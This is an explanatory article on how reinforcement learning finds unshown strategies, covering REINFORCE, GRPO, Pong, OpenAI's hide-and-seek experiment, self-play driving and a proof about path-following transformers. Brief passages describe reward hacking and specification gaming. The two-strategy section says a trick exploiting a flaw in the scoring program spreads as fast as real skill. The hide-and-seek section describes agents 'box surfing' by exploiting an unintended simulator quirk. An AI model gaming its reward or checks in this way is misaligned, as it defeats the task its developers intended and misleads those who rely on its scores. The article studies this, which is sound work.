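# Guess-and-check learning: how reinforcement learning finds strategies a model was never shown

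## How a model learns from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program gets better at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a score for each attempt. Nobody shows the program a correct performance. Its attempts vary because chance plays a part in them. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm makes the choices that preceded high scores more likely and those that preceded low scores less likely. Researchers developed the method on small control problems and games. Developers of large language models now use it to train the models to solve mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer.

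This process can produce a strategy that no person demonstrated, and the strategy can become reliable before anyone has explained why it works. The update rule behind the process is more than thirty years old and takes only a few lines to derive.

### One round of training

The model being trained is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given situation. For a network that plays a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are joystick moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, made by drawing one action after another at random according to the policy's probabilities. Because the draws are random, two rollouts of the same problem will usually differ.

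An *outcome reward* depends only on how the rollout ended, and is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *process reward* scores intermediate steps, which requires a way to judge whether a step is good.

In each round, the model attempts a batch of problems, producing one or more rollouts for each. A scoring program assigns each rollout a reward, perhaps by comparing its answer with a known one or by running tests on its code. The training algorithm then calculates how to change the network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities, to make a given rollout slightly more probable. It changes the weights in that direction for rollouts that scored well and in the opposite direction for rollouts that scored badly. The next round samples from the updated model, so the training data change as the model does.

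Wolfe's *REINFORCE*, a tutorial on these methods for language models, describes two ways to define an action. Each token can be an action, or the whole response can be a single action that gets a single reward. The two definitions are consistent because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Treating the whole response as one action is simpler when the only reward comes at the end.

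The *base model* is the language model before the reinforcement learning discussed here. It has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, so its first attempts at an arithmetic problem look like arithmetic. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text that precedes the answer. The chain of thought is part of the rollout, but an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If that answer is right, training makes all of the text that led up to it more likely, including any unsound reasoning.

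Researchers often compare models before and after training by reporting *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is about 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The model can produce correct solutions, but rarely does so on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning acts most directly on pass@1.

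### Scores in place of worked examples

The more familiar way to train a network is to supply the right output. In supervised fine-tuning, people or programs pair questions with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Every method in the survey changes the weights by adding up terms, and each term is the direction that makes some token more probable, multiplied by a number called the gradient coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a curated collection and the coefficient is always 1, while in the simplest reinforcement learning, the model generates the text and the coefficient is the reward.

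Training on human-written answers and reinforcement learning are more similar than their names suggest. In rejection fine-tuning, a fixed model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and training treats the rest as if a person had written them. If the answers come instead from the model in its current state, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each answer has the same coefficient in the training update as in plain reinforcement learning.

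Writing a worked example requires knowing how to solve the problem, but writing a scoring program requires only a test for success. For many problems, a test is much easier to come up with. Someone who has no idea how to factor a number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. However, a 500-token worked solution shows the model which token to choose at each of 500 steps, while a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information about the entire attempt, so reinforcement learning compensates by using many attempts.

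### The REINFORCE update

The rule that converts scores into weight changes comes from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He considered networks whose units produce their outputs partly at random. After each trial, the network receives one number, called the reinforcement. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average score the policy would earn over endlessly many attempts.

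For a given problem, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces rollout y, and let r(y) be that rollout's reward. The expected reward is a sum over all possible rollouts:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

To improve J in small steps, one needs its gradient, written ∇J, which lists for each weight how much J changes when that weight changes slightly. The reward of a finished rollout does not depend on the weights. An answer of "42" is right or wrong no matter which network wrote it. Only the probabilities vary, so

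∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the possible rollouts are far too many to list. Calculus offers a way round. The derivative of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by its value, which means that ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is now an average of r(y) ∇log π(y), with each rollout weighted by how often the policy produces it, so we can estimate it by sampling. We run the policy, multiply each rollout's score by the direction that makes that rollout more probable, average the results, and take a small step in the resulting direction. The estimate is noisy, but its errors average to zero.

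For a rollout of many actions, the logarithm turns the product of the actions' probabilities into a sum, so ∇log π(y) has one term per action. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how a network's outputs depend on its weights, computes each term. If an environment such as a game responds unpredictably, the probabilities of its responses also enter the product, but they drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the network's weights.

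Williams wrote the change to a single weight w as

Δw = α (r − b) e

Here α is a small positive learning rate, b is a baseline subtracted from the reward, and e, the "characteristic eligibility", is the derivative of the log probability of the output with respect to w. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that when all weights share one learning rate, it equals α times the gradient of expected reward. He proved the same for episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, as when a language model is graded only on its final answer.

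In this derivation, the reward is only a number attached to a finished rollout, and no step differentiates it. Ordinary backpropagation can train a network through a chain of computations only if every computation has a slope. The result of a chess game has no useful slope, and neither does the verdict of a test suite, which jumps from fail to pass. Williams describes REINFORCE as instead measuring the correlation between variations in the network's behaviour and the resulting variations in performance.

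The procedure does not require anyone to understand the reward. The expected reward is a definite function of the weights, but as Williams notes, the learning system is not given this function, and it builds no model of it. He suggested that "non-model-based" might describe his algorithms better than the "simple" in his title. A language model may write out good reasons in its chain of thought, but the update makes no use of whether they are good.

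### Guessing at actions and guessing at weights

This kind of learning is informally called "guess and check". Karpathy's essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the phrase for policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. OpenAI's post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), which Karpathy co-wrote, describes reinforcement learning as guess and check on actions, and evolution strategies as guess and check on parameters, another word for the weights.

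An evolution strategy makes, for example, 100 slightly different copies of a network by adding random noise to every weight. Each copy plays the game and collects a total reward. The new weights are an average of the copies' weights, with the more successful copies counting for more. The copies don't need to act randomly, because their different weights already make their attempts differ. In reinforcement learning, a single network makes all the attempts, and they differ because it draws its actions at random.

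Guessing at weights needs no backpropagation, and the machines involved have to exchange only a few numbers. The OpenAI team trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm took about 10 hours on 32 cores. On the simulated-body tasks, the method needed more experience, up to about ten times as much, to reach the same performance. Guessing at weights also explores differently from guessing at actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must fetch a key, which random actions occasionally reach but a network with random weights almost never does.

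The procedures are closely related mathematically. The post points out that an evolution strategy is REINFORCE with the entire set of weights treated as one action. In the language-model methods that descend from Williams's rule, the actions are words. These methods vary the words and change the weights only after the attempts are scored.

### Baselines, advantages and GRPO

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE strengthens every success and does nothing after a failure. If the rewards were test marks between 60 and 90, it would strengthen everything the policy happened to try. Better attempts would still receive larger pushes, so the average update would be correct, but a great deal would depend on the luck of which attempts came up. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces that dependence. It adds no bias, provided that b does not depend on the sampled rollout, because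 the probabilities of all rollouts always sum to 1:

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The natural baseline to subtract from each reward is the policy's average reward on the same task. The difference between a rollout's reward and that average is its *advantage*. If the policy averages 75 on a task, an attempt that earns 70 has an advantage of −5, and the update now makes that attempt less likely.

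Williams had no theory of which baseline is best, but he reported that an adaptive one can make learning much faster and sometimes changes its outcome. His simplest case is a single unit that chooses between two outputs, each with a fixed positive reward. Without a baseline, the unit may settle on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update moves it towards the better one.

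Estimating the average takes some work. Many algorithms train a second network, a critic, to predict the expected reward, and for a language model the critic can be another large model that occupies as much memory as the first. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the critic by brute sampling. For each problem the policy produces a group of rollouts, and the algorithm computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their rewards. Each rollout then gets the advantage

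A = (r − μ) / σ

In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. With seven successes and one failure, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. A rare success therefore moves the weights much more than a routine one.

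If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight succeed. Groups with no successes are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups. Wang and colleagues describe several later recipes that discard groups whose rewards are all equal and use the computation on problems with mixed results. If the model never solves a task, as with the Manufactoria puzzles discussed later, no group has mixed results and the learning signal has to come from somewhere else.

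Full GRPO has two safeguards against changing the policy too fast. The rollouts may come from a slightly older version of the policy, so the algorithm multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the algorithm stops pushing the token's probability further in that direction. A separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen reference copy. OLMo 3, an openly documented language model, was trained without this penalty. Its training also omitted the division by σ, because a small σ inflates the advantages on problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

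GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so it encourages a pointless detour in a successful solution as much as the step that mattered, and discourages a good idea in a failed attempt. Williams blamed this even spreading of credit for REINFORCE being "especially slow" on long episodes. The model still learns, because the misplaced credit averages out over many rollouts, as it does in Pong.

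### A worked example with two strategies

A *strategy* here means an approach to a class of problems that an observer could recognise across different problems. Suppose a model has two strategies. It uses strategy A in 2% of its attempts, and A succeeds 80% of the time. It uses strategy B in the other 98%, and B succeeds 10% of the time. The model's overall success rate is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.4%.

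In 1,000 attempts, the model uses A 20 times and succeeds 16 times. It uses B 980 times and succeeds 98 times. About six in seven rewarded attempts therefore use B, the worse strategy, so one might expect training to entrench it.

To see what happens instead, give the policy one adjustable preference for each strategy, a for A and b for B (no longer the baseline), and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function that language models use to choose tokens. The probability of A is then

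p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Differentiating log p shows that a success with A raises the preference for A in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.98 at the start. Differentiating log(1 − p) shows that a success with B lowers the preference for A in proportion to p, which is 0.02 at the start. The 16 successes with A therefore contribute 16 × 0.98 = 15.68 upwards, and the 98 successes with B contribute 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 downwards. Over a thousand attempts, the preference for A rises by the difference, 13.72, times the learning rate. A success with something the policy already does nearly all the time hardly changes its preferences, because the policy can't do it much more often.

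Subtracting the average reward of 0.114 as a baseline gives the same total. Attempts with A then have an average advantage of +0.686 and attempts with B an average advantage of −0.014, and their effects again sum to 13.72.

In general the preference for A rises at the rate Δp(1−p), where Δ is the difference between the two success rates, here 0.7. The preference for B falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 2Δp(1−p). The probability p in turn responds to a change in the gap in proportion to p(1−p). Multiplying the two gives

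dp/dt = 2Δp²(1−p)²

where t is the number of update steps times the learning rate. When p is small it matters twice. A has to come up before it can earn any reward, and a given change in preference shifts a small probability by only a small amount.

This equation has an exact solution. The table shows how long A takes to reach various probabilities from a starting probability of 2% or 0.2%.

| Probability of A | Overall success rate | Time, starting from 2% | Time, starting from 0.2% |
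|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10.1% | – | 0 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 0 | 325 |
| 10% | 17% | 31 | 356 |
| 20% | 24% | 36 | 361 |
| 50% | 45% | 41 | 365 |
| 80% | 66% | 45 | 370 |
| 90% | 73% | 50 | 375 |

If A starts at 2%, it takes about 41 units of time to reach 50% and spends 31 of them below 10%. It then goes from 20% to 80% in about 9 units. At the halfway point, p is growing about 160 times as fast as it did at the start. The overall success rate creeps from 11% to 17% over a long stretch, then climbs to 66% in less than half that time. If A starts at 0.2%, it takes 365 units to reach 50% and spends 356 of them below 10%, but the climb at the end is the same. As long as p is small, the wait is roughly 1/(2Δp₀), where p₀ is the starting probability, so a strategy that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to emerge, and one with a starting probability of zero never emerges.

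We should therefore expect a rule that does the same thing at every step to produce a sudden rise in the training curve. The rise may coincide with some discovery inside the model, but the curve alone is not evidence of one. A flat curve is also poor evidence that nothing is happening, since A becomes five times as common on the plateau before the climb.

The equation contains no information about the strategies other than Δ and p. A might be careful algebra or a trick that exploits a flaw in the scoring program, and with the same success rates the two would spread at the same speed. The update favors A whenever A succeeds more often than B, with no explanation needed from the model or its developers.

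The most important thing the example leaves out is chance. The equation follows the average update, while real training works with limited samples. At p = 2%, only 15% of groups of eight contain an attempt with A, and at 0.2% fewer than 2% do. A run of lucky successes with B can make A so rare that it practically never comes up again. Williams discusses a simple two-action version of REINFORCE that mathematicians had shown can settle permanently on the worse action, even though on average it always moves towards the better one. It is like a random walk that leans to the right but can still fall off the left edge. For the wider family of algorithms, he conjectured that the probability of a bad ending is "typically comfortably small".

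GRPO's division by σ also changes the timing. With large groups, it would make learning in this example about three times as fast at the start and about twice as fast in the middle, which would shorten the plateau but leave the curve's shape much the same.

### Why success on one problem carries over to others

The example treats all attempts as if they drew on the same two preferences. A language model, however, trains on thousands of different problems and may see each one only a few times. The same weights produce the probabilities for every problem, so an update after one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. If the model instead kept a table with a separate row of preferences for each problem, each row would have its own plateau to cross, and experience with one problem wouldn't help with the next.

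The simplest network in Williams's paper shows how this works. It is a single unit that outputs y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise, and p depends on a weighted sum of its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. The REINFORCE update for the weight on input j is

Δwⱼ = α (r − b)(y − p) xⱼ

where b is once more the baseline. Only the weights on active inputs change. Now present a different problem, with inputs x′. The weighted sum for that problem has shifted too, by

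α (r − b)(y − p) Σ xⱼx′ⱼ

and the last factor measures how far the two sets of inputs overlap. If the first problem switches on four inputs and the second shares three of them, the second receives three-quarters of the shift that the first does. If they share none, it receives nothing.

A large network behaves similarly when updates are small. After an update on one rollout, the log probability of another response to another problem changes by approximately the learning rate, times the advantage, times the overlap (dot product) between the two responses' gradients ∇log π. For two algebra problems with different numbers and wording, the gradients presumably overlap a good deal at the point where the model either starts to substitute variables or just writes down a guess. The actual overlap depends on what the model learned before, and only experiments can establish it.

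Over many problems, this sharing favours strategies over particular answers. Writing "17" earns a reward on a problem whose answer is 17 but not on most others, so the pushes towards and away from it largely cancel. If a habit raises the success rate on many problems, they all push the model towards it. In the two-strategy equation, attempts at all problems that draw on a shared preference count towards the same t. If A has the same edge on a thousand such problems, it can cross the plateau with a thousandth as many attempts at each as it would need on one problem alone.

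The sharing can also strengthen A on problems where B would do better. What spreads, and how far, depends on which problems the network represents as similar, and A may not work on all of them. If the training set includes problems where B is better, failures on them will weaken the preference for A or teach the network to tell the cases apart. Otherwise, the mistaken preference stays.

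## Pong and hide-and-seek: strategies learned without prior knowledge

Developers now often start reinforcement learning from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. In the 2010s they more often started from a network with random weights, which had no information about balls, walls or opponents and made random moves at first. Two experiments from that period show how much such a network can learn from scores alone. The Pong experiment is small enough to follow in detail, and the hide-and-seek experiment produced behaviour that surprised its designers.

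### A network that learned Pong

Karpathy's 2016 essay describes a network that learned to play the Atari game Pong, in which two players slide paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. The network played against a hand-programmed opponent. It received +1 when the ball got past the opponent, −1 when its own paddle missed the ball, and 0 otherwise. It had no examples of human play and no information about which paddle it controlled.

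One frame of Pong consists of 100,800 numbers. Karpathy's program crops the frame, shrinks it to an 80 × 80 grid, blanks out the background and marks the paddles and the ball. It then subtracts the previous frame, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The 6,400 results go to a layer of 200 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all 6,400 and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final unit combines the 200 outputs into a probability of moving the paddle up, and the program uses that probability to pick up or down at random. The network has about 1.28 million weights, all random at the start. The simplified picture contains a little of the programmer's knowledge of Pong, but no advice on how to play.

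The program changed the network's weights after every ten matches, each played until one side had 21 points. Karpathy counts every point as one game because every point brings a reward. After three nights of training on his laptop, the network was slightly better than its opponent. By then the network had played about 200,000 games in about 8,000 matches, and the program had changed its weights about 800 times.

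The trained network waits for the ball, then dashes across at the last moment and hits it with the edge of the paddle, which sends it off fast and at a steep angle. It can score several points in a row this way. Karpathy points out that a person could find the same strategy by reasoning that the opponent is slow, so a ball with a lot of vertical speed should beat it. The training algorithm involves no such reasoning. Presumably the paddle's edge sometimes hit the ball by accident, those games ended in +1 more often than others, and the REINFORCE update made the preceding movements more likely.

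### Why blunders in won games do little harm

A game might contain 200 decisions, yet it yields a single reward. Working out which decisions deserve the credit is the *credit assignment problem*, which the simplest policy gradient does not address within a game. In Karpathy's example, the network plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. The update encourages all 2,400 decisions in the won games and discourages all 17,600 in the lost ones. But some decisions in the won games were blunders that happened not to matter, and some in the lost games were good, such as a clean return at frame 50 of a game that the network lost with a miss at frame 150.

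This works anyway because the policy chooses its moves at random. Suppose the ball is heading for the top of the screen and the paddle is in the middle. The random draw between up and down has no connection with the luck in the rest of the game, so over many games good and bad luck affect both choices equally, as in a randomised trial. A blunder will sometimes appear in a won game, and training will wrongly make it more likely. But wins follow the blunder less often than the better move, so the updates add up in favour of the better move. Some moves make no difference, such as those the paddle makes after the ball has gone past the opponent. The updates to those moves average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias.

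The number of games this takes depends on how much the choice matters. Suppose that moving up leads to a win 60% of the time and moving down 50% of the time. If the policy tries each move in n games, the difference between the two observed win rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.7 / √n

Each move needs about 200 games (√n ≈ 14) for the true difference of 0.1 to equal two standard errors. The better move will then have the better record about 98% of the time. If the win rates are 51% and 50%, the difference is a tenth as large, and each move needs about 20,000 games. When both win rates are near 50%, each move needs roughly 2/d² games, where d is the difference in win rates.

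Karpathy's network made each update after about 250 games. If a choice came up once per game and the policy split evenly between two options, each would get about 125 trials. A difference of ten percentage points in their success rates would then push the weights in the right direction about 94% of the time, but a difference of one point would do so only 56% of the time. Over all 200,000 games, that one-point difference would amount to more than four standard errors. The algorithm takes a small step after every batch, even when the evidence is inconclusive, and the mistaken steps largely cancel while the correct ones accumulate. Real training is messier because the value of a move changes as the rest of the network's play improves. But similar screens share weights, so the network can learn from trials that don't involve exactly the same picture.

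The averaging works only when the policy sometimes moves up and sometimes moves down in the same situation. If it always moves up, it can't learn from its games what moving down would have achieved.

The published program also reduces a move's share of the credit by 1% for every frame between the move and the end of the point, so a move 20 frames before the end gets about 82% of the reward and one 200 frames before gets about 13%. It then standardises the results, as GRPO does. Reducing the shares limits the noise from distant moves, but it gives the most credit to the last moves of a point. When the point is won, those moves usually came too late to matter, so averaging has to remove that error as well.

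Karpathy criticized the same problem in language models much more harshly in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He described learning from a single final score as "sucking supervision through a straw", and said that a person would instead review a solution and decide which parts had gone well. His complaint is about waste, because this kind of noise slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction on average.

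### How a person learns the same game

Karpathy's essay contrasts how people and policy-gradient networks learn Pong. A person can start playing after hearing one sentence about the paddle and the ball. People already expect the ball to bounce and keep its speed, and they assume that the opponent is trying to win. They can also work out what would happen without trying it, just as a driver can avoid walls without ever having hit one. A policy-gradient network, however, must receive a reward many times before its behaviour changes much.

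He adds that if someone rearranged the screen's pixels in a fixed random order, a person could probably no longer follow the game. The network would still learn just as well, because each of its units connects to every pixel and its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a simple platform game. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with new textures that made it hard to recognise objects or guess the goal, and they took about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. The program needed about 4 million inputs for either version, even with an extra incentive to explore, which was added because standard methods were too slow to finish.

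In a larger game, the researchers disguised everything that might help a player interpret the screen. The average time rose from 1.8 minutes to 20, average deaths rose from about 3 to 40, and the players' paths became almost random. These players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves a character left, so they began with more knowledge than the network did. Even so, the experiment shows that much of the human advantage in such games comes from knowledge that people acquired elsewhere.

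### Hide-and-seek

The opponent in Pong followed a fixed program. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied a game of hide-and-seek in which both sides learn. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40%, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far from the play area gets −10. No reward depends on touching a box or a ramp.

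The default network had 1.6 million weights, not many more than the Pong network, and all the agents shared them. Each agent received the positions, speeds and sizes of the objects in its view, rather than pixels. It could move, grab an object or lock one in place. The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that uses a critic and limits changes to an action's probability in the same way as GRPO. They trained by *self-play*, in which both teams use the current policy, so each team's opponents improve along with it.

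Six stages of play appeared in this order. The episode counts come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Team | New strategy | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | About 25 million |
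| Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter | About 458 million |

The researchers had expected no new strategies once the hiders locked the ramps, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. Riding on the box, which the researchers named "box surfing", works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't standing on the ground. If the agent grips a box while on top of it, the box moves too. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, acknowledged it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

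### How each strategy made the next one pay

At the start of training, a seeker has little to gain from a ramp, because the hiders are out in the open and dragging a ramp keeps it from chasing them. Once the hiders lock themselves in, chasing stops working, and a seeker that happens to push a ramp against the shelter and go over the wall earns a reward that other seekers miss. In terms of the earlier two-strategy example, ramp use's edge in success rate, Δ, is close to zero or negative at first and becomes large when the hiders start using shelters. As ramp use spreads, ordinary shelters become unsafe, and hiders that first move the ramps away begin to do better than those that don't.

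Baker and colleagues call the result an *autocurriculum*, a series of new tasks that competitors create for one another. These tasks serve as intermediate steps that nobody designed. In an invented example, if a strategy takes four actions in a row and an untrained agent gets each one right one time in twenty, it will complete the sequence about once in 160,000 attempts. If earlier stages have already made three of the actions habitual, it will do so about once in twenty. By the time the hiders were locking the ramps away, the seekers could already move objects and climb ramps. To find box surfing, they still had to bring a box to a locked ramp, step onto the box and move while gripping it. Even with those skills, this took about 270 million more episodes. The seekers found the strategy through a long search that mostly reused actions they had already learned, though the finished strategy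 looks like a flash of insight.

The team compared competition with another way to encourage exploration, which was to reward agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the reward depended only on the positions of boxes, the agents moved the boxes a great deal but without apparent purpose. When it depended on a fuller description of the arena, they moved them much less. A designer who uses this method therefore has to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents' behavior determines what is worth trying.

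Competition alone was not enough to produce all six stages. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two appeared, but restoring the random walls brought back all six. Averaging over larger batches also mattered. Runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the ramp-locking stage, while runs with batches two to four times the larger of those sizes did. This roughly fits the sample-size arithmetic, though the team did not isolate the cause. Letting the critic see the whole arena during training, including objects hidden from the agents, helped too. When the critic had only the agents' limited view, training with the same amount of computation never got past ramp use.

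Self-play makes progress harder to measure. A rising score against Pong's fixed opponent means better play. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

The strategies still worked when the researchers added a few more hiders, ramps or boxes than the agents had trained with, and the hiders' reward declined only gradually. They were much less useful for other tasks. The team gave trained agents five new tests with the same kinds of objects, and hide-and-seek experience gave a slight advantage on three. On another, which involved building a shelter around a cylinder, the experienced agents learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, although they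 had built shelters in millions of games. This is evidence against the agents having learned a general idea of shelter. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse them easily.

Self-play can also fit a policy too closely to the agents it trained with. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies trained without human data on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. In test scenarios, they got through intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among the policies but are incompatible with people. They added 30 minutes of recorded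 human driving to the training, and the resulting policies could coordinate with human trajectories they had not trained on.

### The cost of starting from nothing

At one minute per game, a person would need about 870 years of continuous play to finish 458 million games of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues attribute the need for so many games to the distance between the reward and the behaviour, since the score depends only on whether a seeker can see a hider and the agents have to learn everything about boxes and ramps for themselves. A fast simulator makes this much play practical. The default model played 132 million episodes in 34 hours to reach the ramp-locking stage, a far higher rate than a physical robot could manage.

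When random behaviour almost never earns a reward, even a fast simulator may not be enough. Karpathy told Patel about an early project of his at OpenAI to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random hardly ever completes a useful task, so it has almost nothing to learn from. He said such a project could use a huge amount of computing without making progress. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

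*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, in which agents that begin with general knowledge quickly reach tool use comparable to the 2019 milestones. According to the paper, the two kinds of learning differ too much for the episode counts to give a direct ratio of efficiency. The two-strategy equation implies that if prior knowledge makes a useful attempt a thousand times more likely at the outset, the wait should be about a thousand times shorter.

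## A path-following task: proof that right-or-wrong rewards can produce step-by-step reasoning

The hide-and-seek agents' networks are too complicated for anyone to prove why training produced strategies that nobody had planned, but such a proof is possible for much smaller models. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a puzzle that takes several steps to solve, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. They proved that policy gradient turns a slight tendency to move in the right direction into a reliable step-by-step method, as long as the training data include enough easy instances.

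### The task

The input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting node. The model must name the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. With chains of four nodes, the input might be

1→5, 8→2, 3→7, 6→4, 7→1, 2→6; start at 3

The chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, so the right answer is 5. The model writes one node at a time, and the rollout ends when it writes the last node of either chain, here 5 or 4. The reward is 1 for 5 and 0 for 4. The model gets 1 for writing "7, 1, 5", but also for guessing "5" immediately or writing "2, 7, 6, 1, 5". Picking one of the two ends at random earns the reward half the time.

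The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the layer's output. The number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of sequential steps for each token it writes. It can do longer calculations only by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back.

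Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that the path-following task requires such intermediate tokens. For any fixed number of layers, some chains are so long that no setting of the weights makes the model reliably name the right end in one step. The same is true if the model can write only a fixed number of intermediate steps. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about circuits, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Roughly, the conjecture is that circuits of constant depth cannot solve every problem that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The limit applies to long chains, so a network with enough layers could still answer the four-node example in one step.

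### Two ways to reach the right end

A single layer is enough if the model can write intermediate nodes. At each node, the layer's weights can direct most of the attention to the outgoing link. For example, at node 3, the model attends to 3→7 and writes 7, then attends to 7→1 and writes 1, and so on to the end.

The reward does not depend on how long this takes. Ran-Milo and colleagues also constructed weights that make the model step backwards most of the time, forwards occasionally, and almost never to the other chain. The model wanders up and down the correct chain until it reaches the end, and it earns almost the full reward. Suppose that in the four-node example the model steps forward 10% of the time and back 90%, except at node 3, where it can only go forward. It will take an average of 201 steps to get from 3 to 5, compared with a minimum of three.

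Policy gradient nevertheless learns the direct route. A partly trained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated node, and after a long jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. Every extra step is another chance to jump. If each step has a 5% chance of a jump, the three-step route avoids one 86% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.93. The wandering walk avoids one only 8% of the time and earns 0.54. Backtracking therefore lowers the average reward during training, even though the reward includes no penalty for length. Researchers call this an *implicit bias*, a preference for some solutions that comes from the training process rather than the stated objective.

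### How training amplifies a slight preference

The theorem covers a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which uses attention scores directly instead of converting them into proportions. The network starts out treating all node labels alike, and training preserves that symmetry, so only three numbers matter: the attention that the current node gives to the link leaving it (α), to the link leading into it (β) and to each of the other links (γ). Each link adds its attention to the scores of the two nodes it joins, and a softmax turns the node scores into probabilities.

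At node 3 in the example, node 7 belongs to the links 3→7 and 7→1, so its score is α + γ. Nodes 1, 2 and 6 each belong to two links and score 2γ, while nodes 4, 5 and 8 each belong to one and score γ. With α = 3 and γ = 1, the model writes 7 with 64% probability. Raising α to 8 increases the probability to 99.6%.

In this example, the untrained model has α = 3 and β = γ = 1. The table shows how often it reaches the right end from each starting node and how much the first step matters.

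| Start | Links to the end | Success rate | If the first step is forward | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 100% | 42% |
| 7 | 2 | 58% | 65% | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 58% | 48% |

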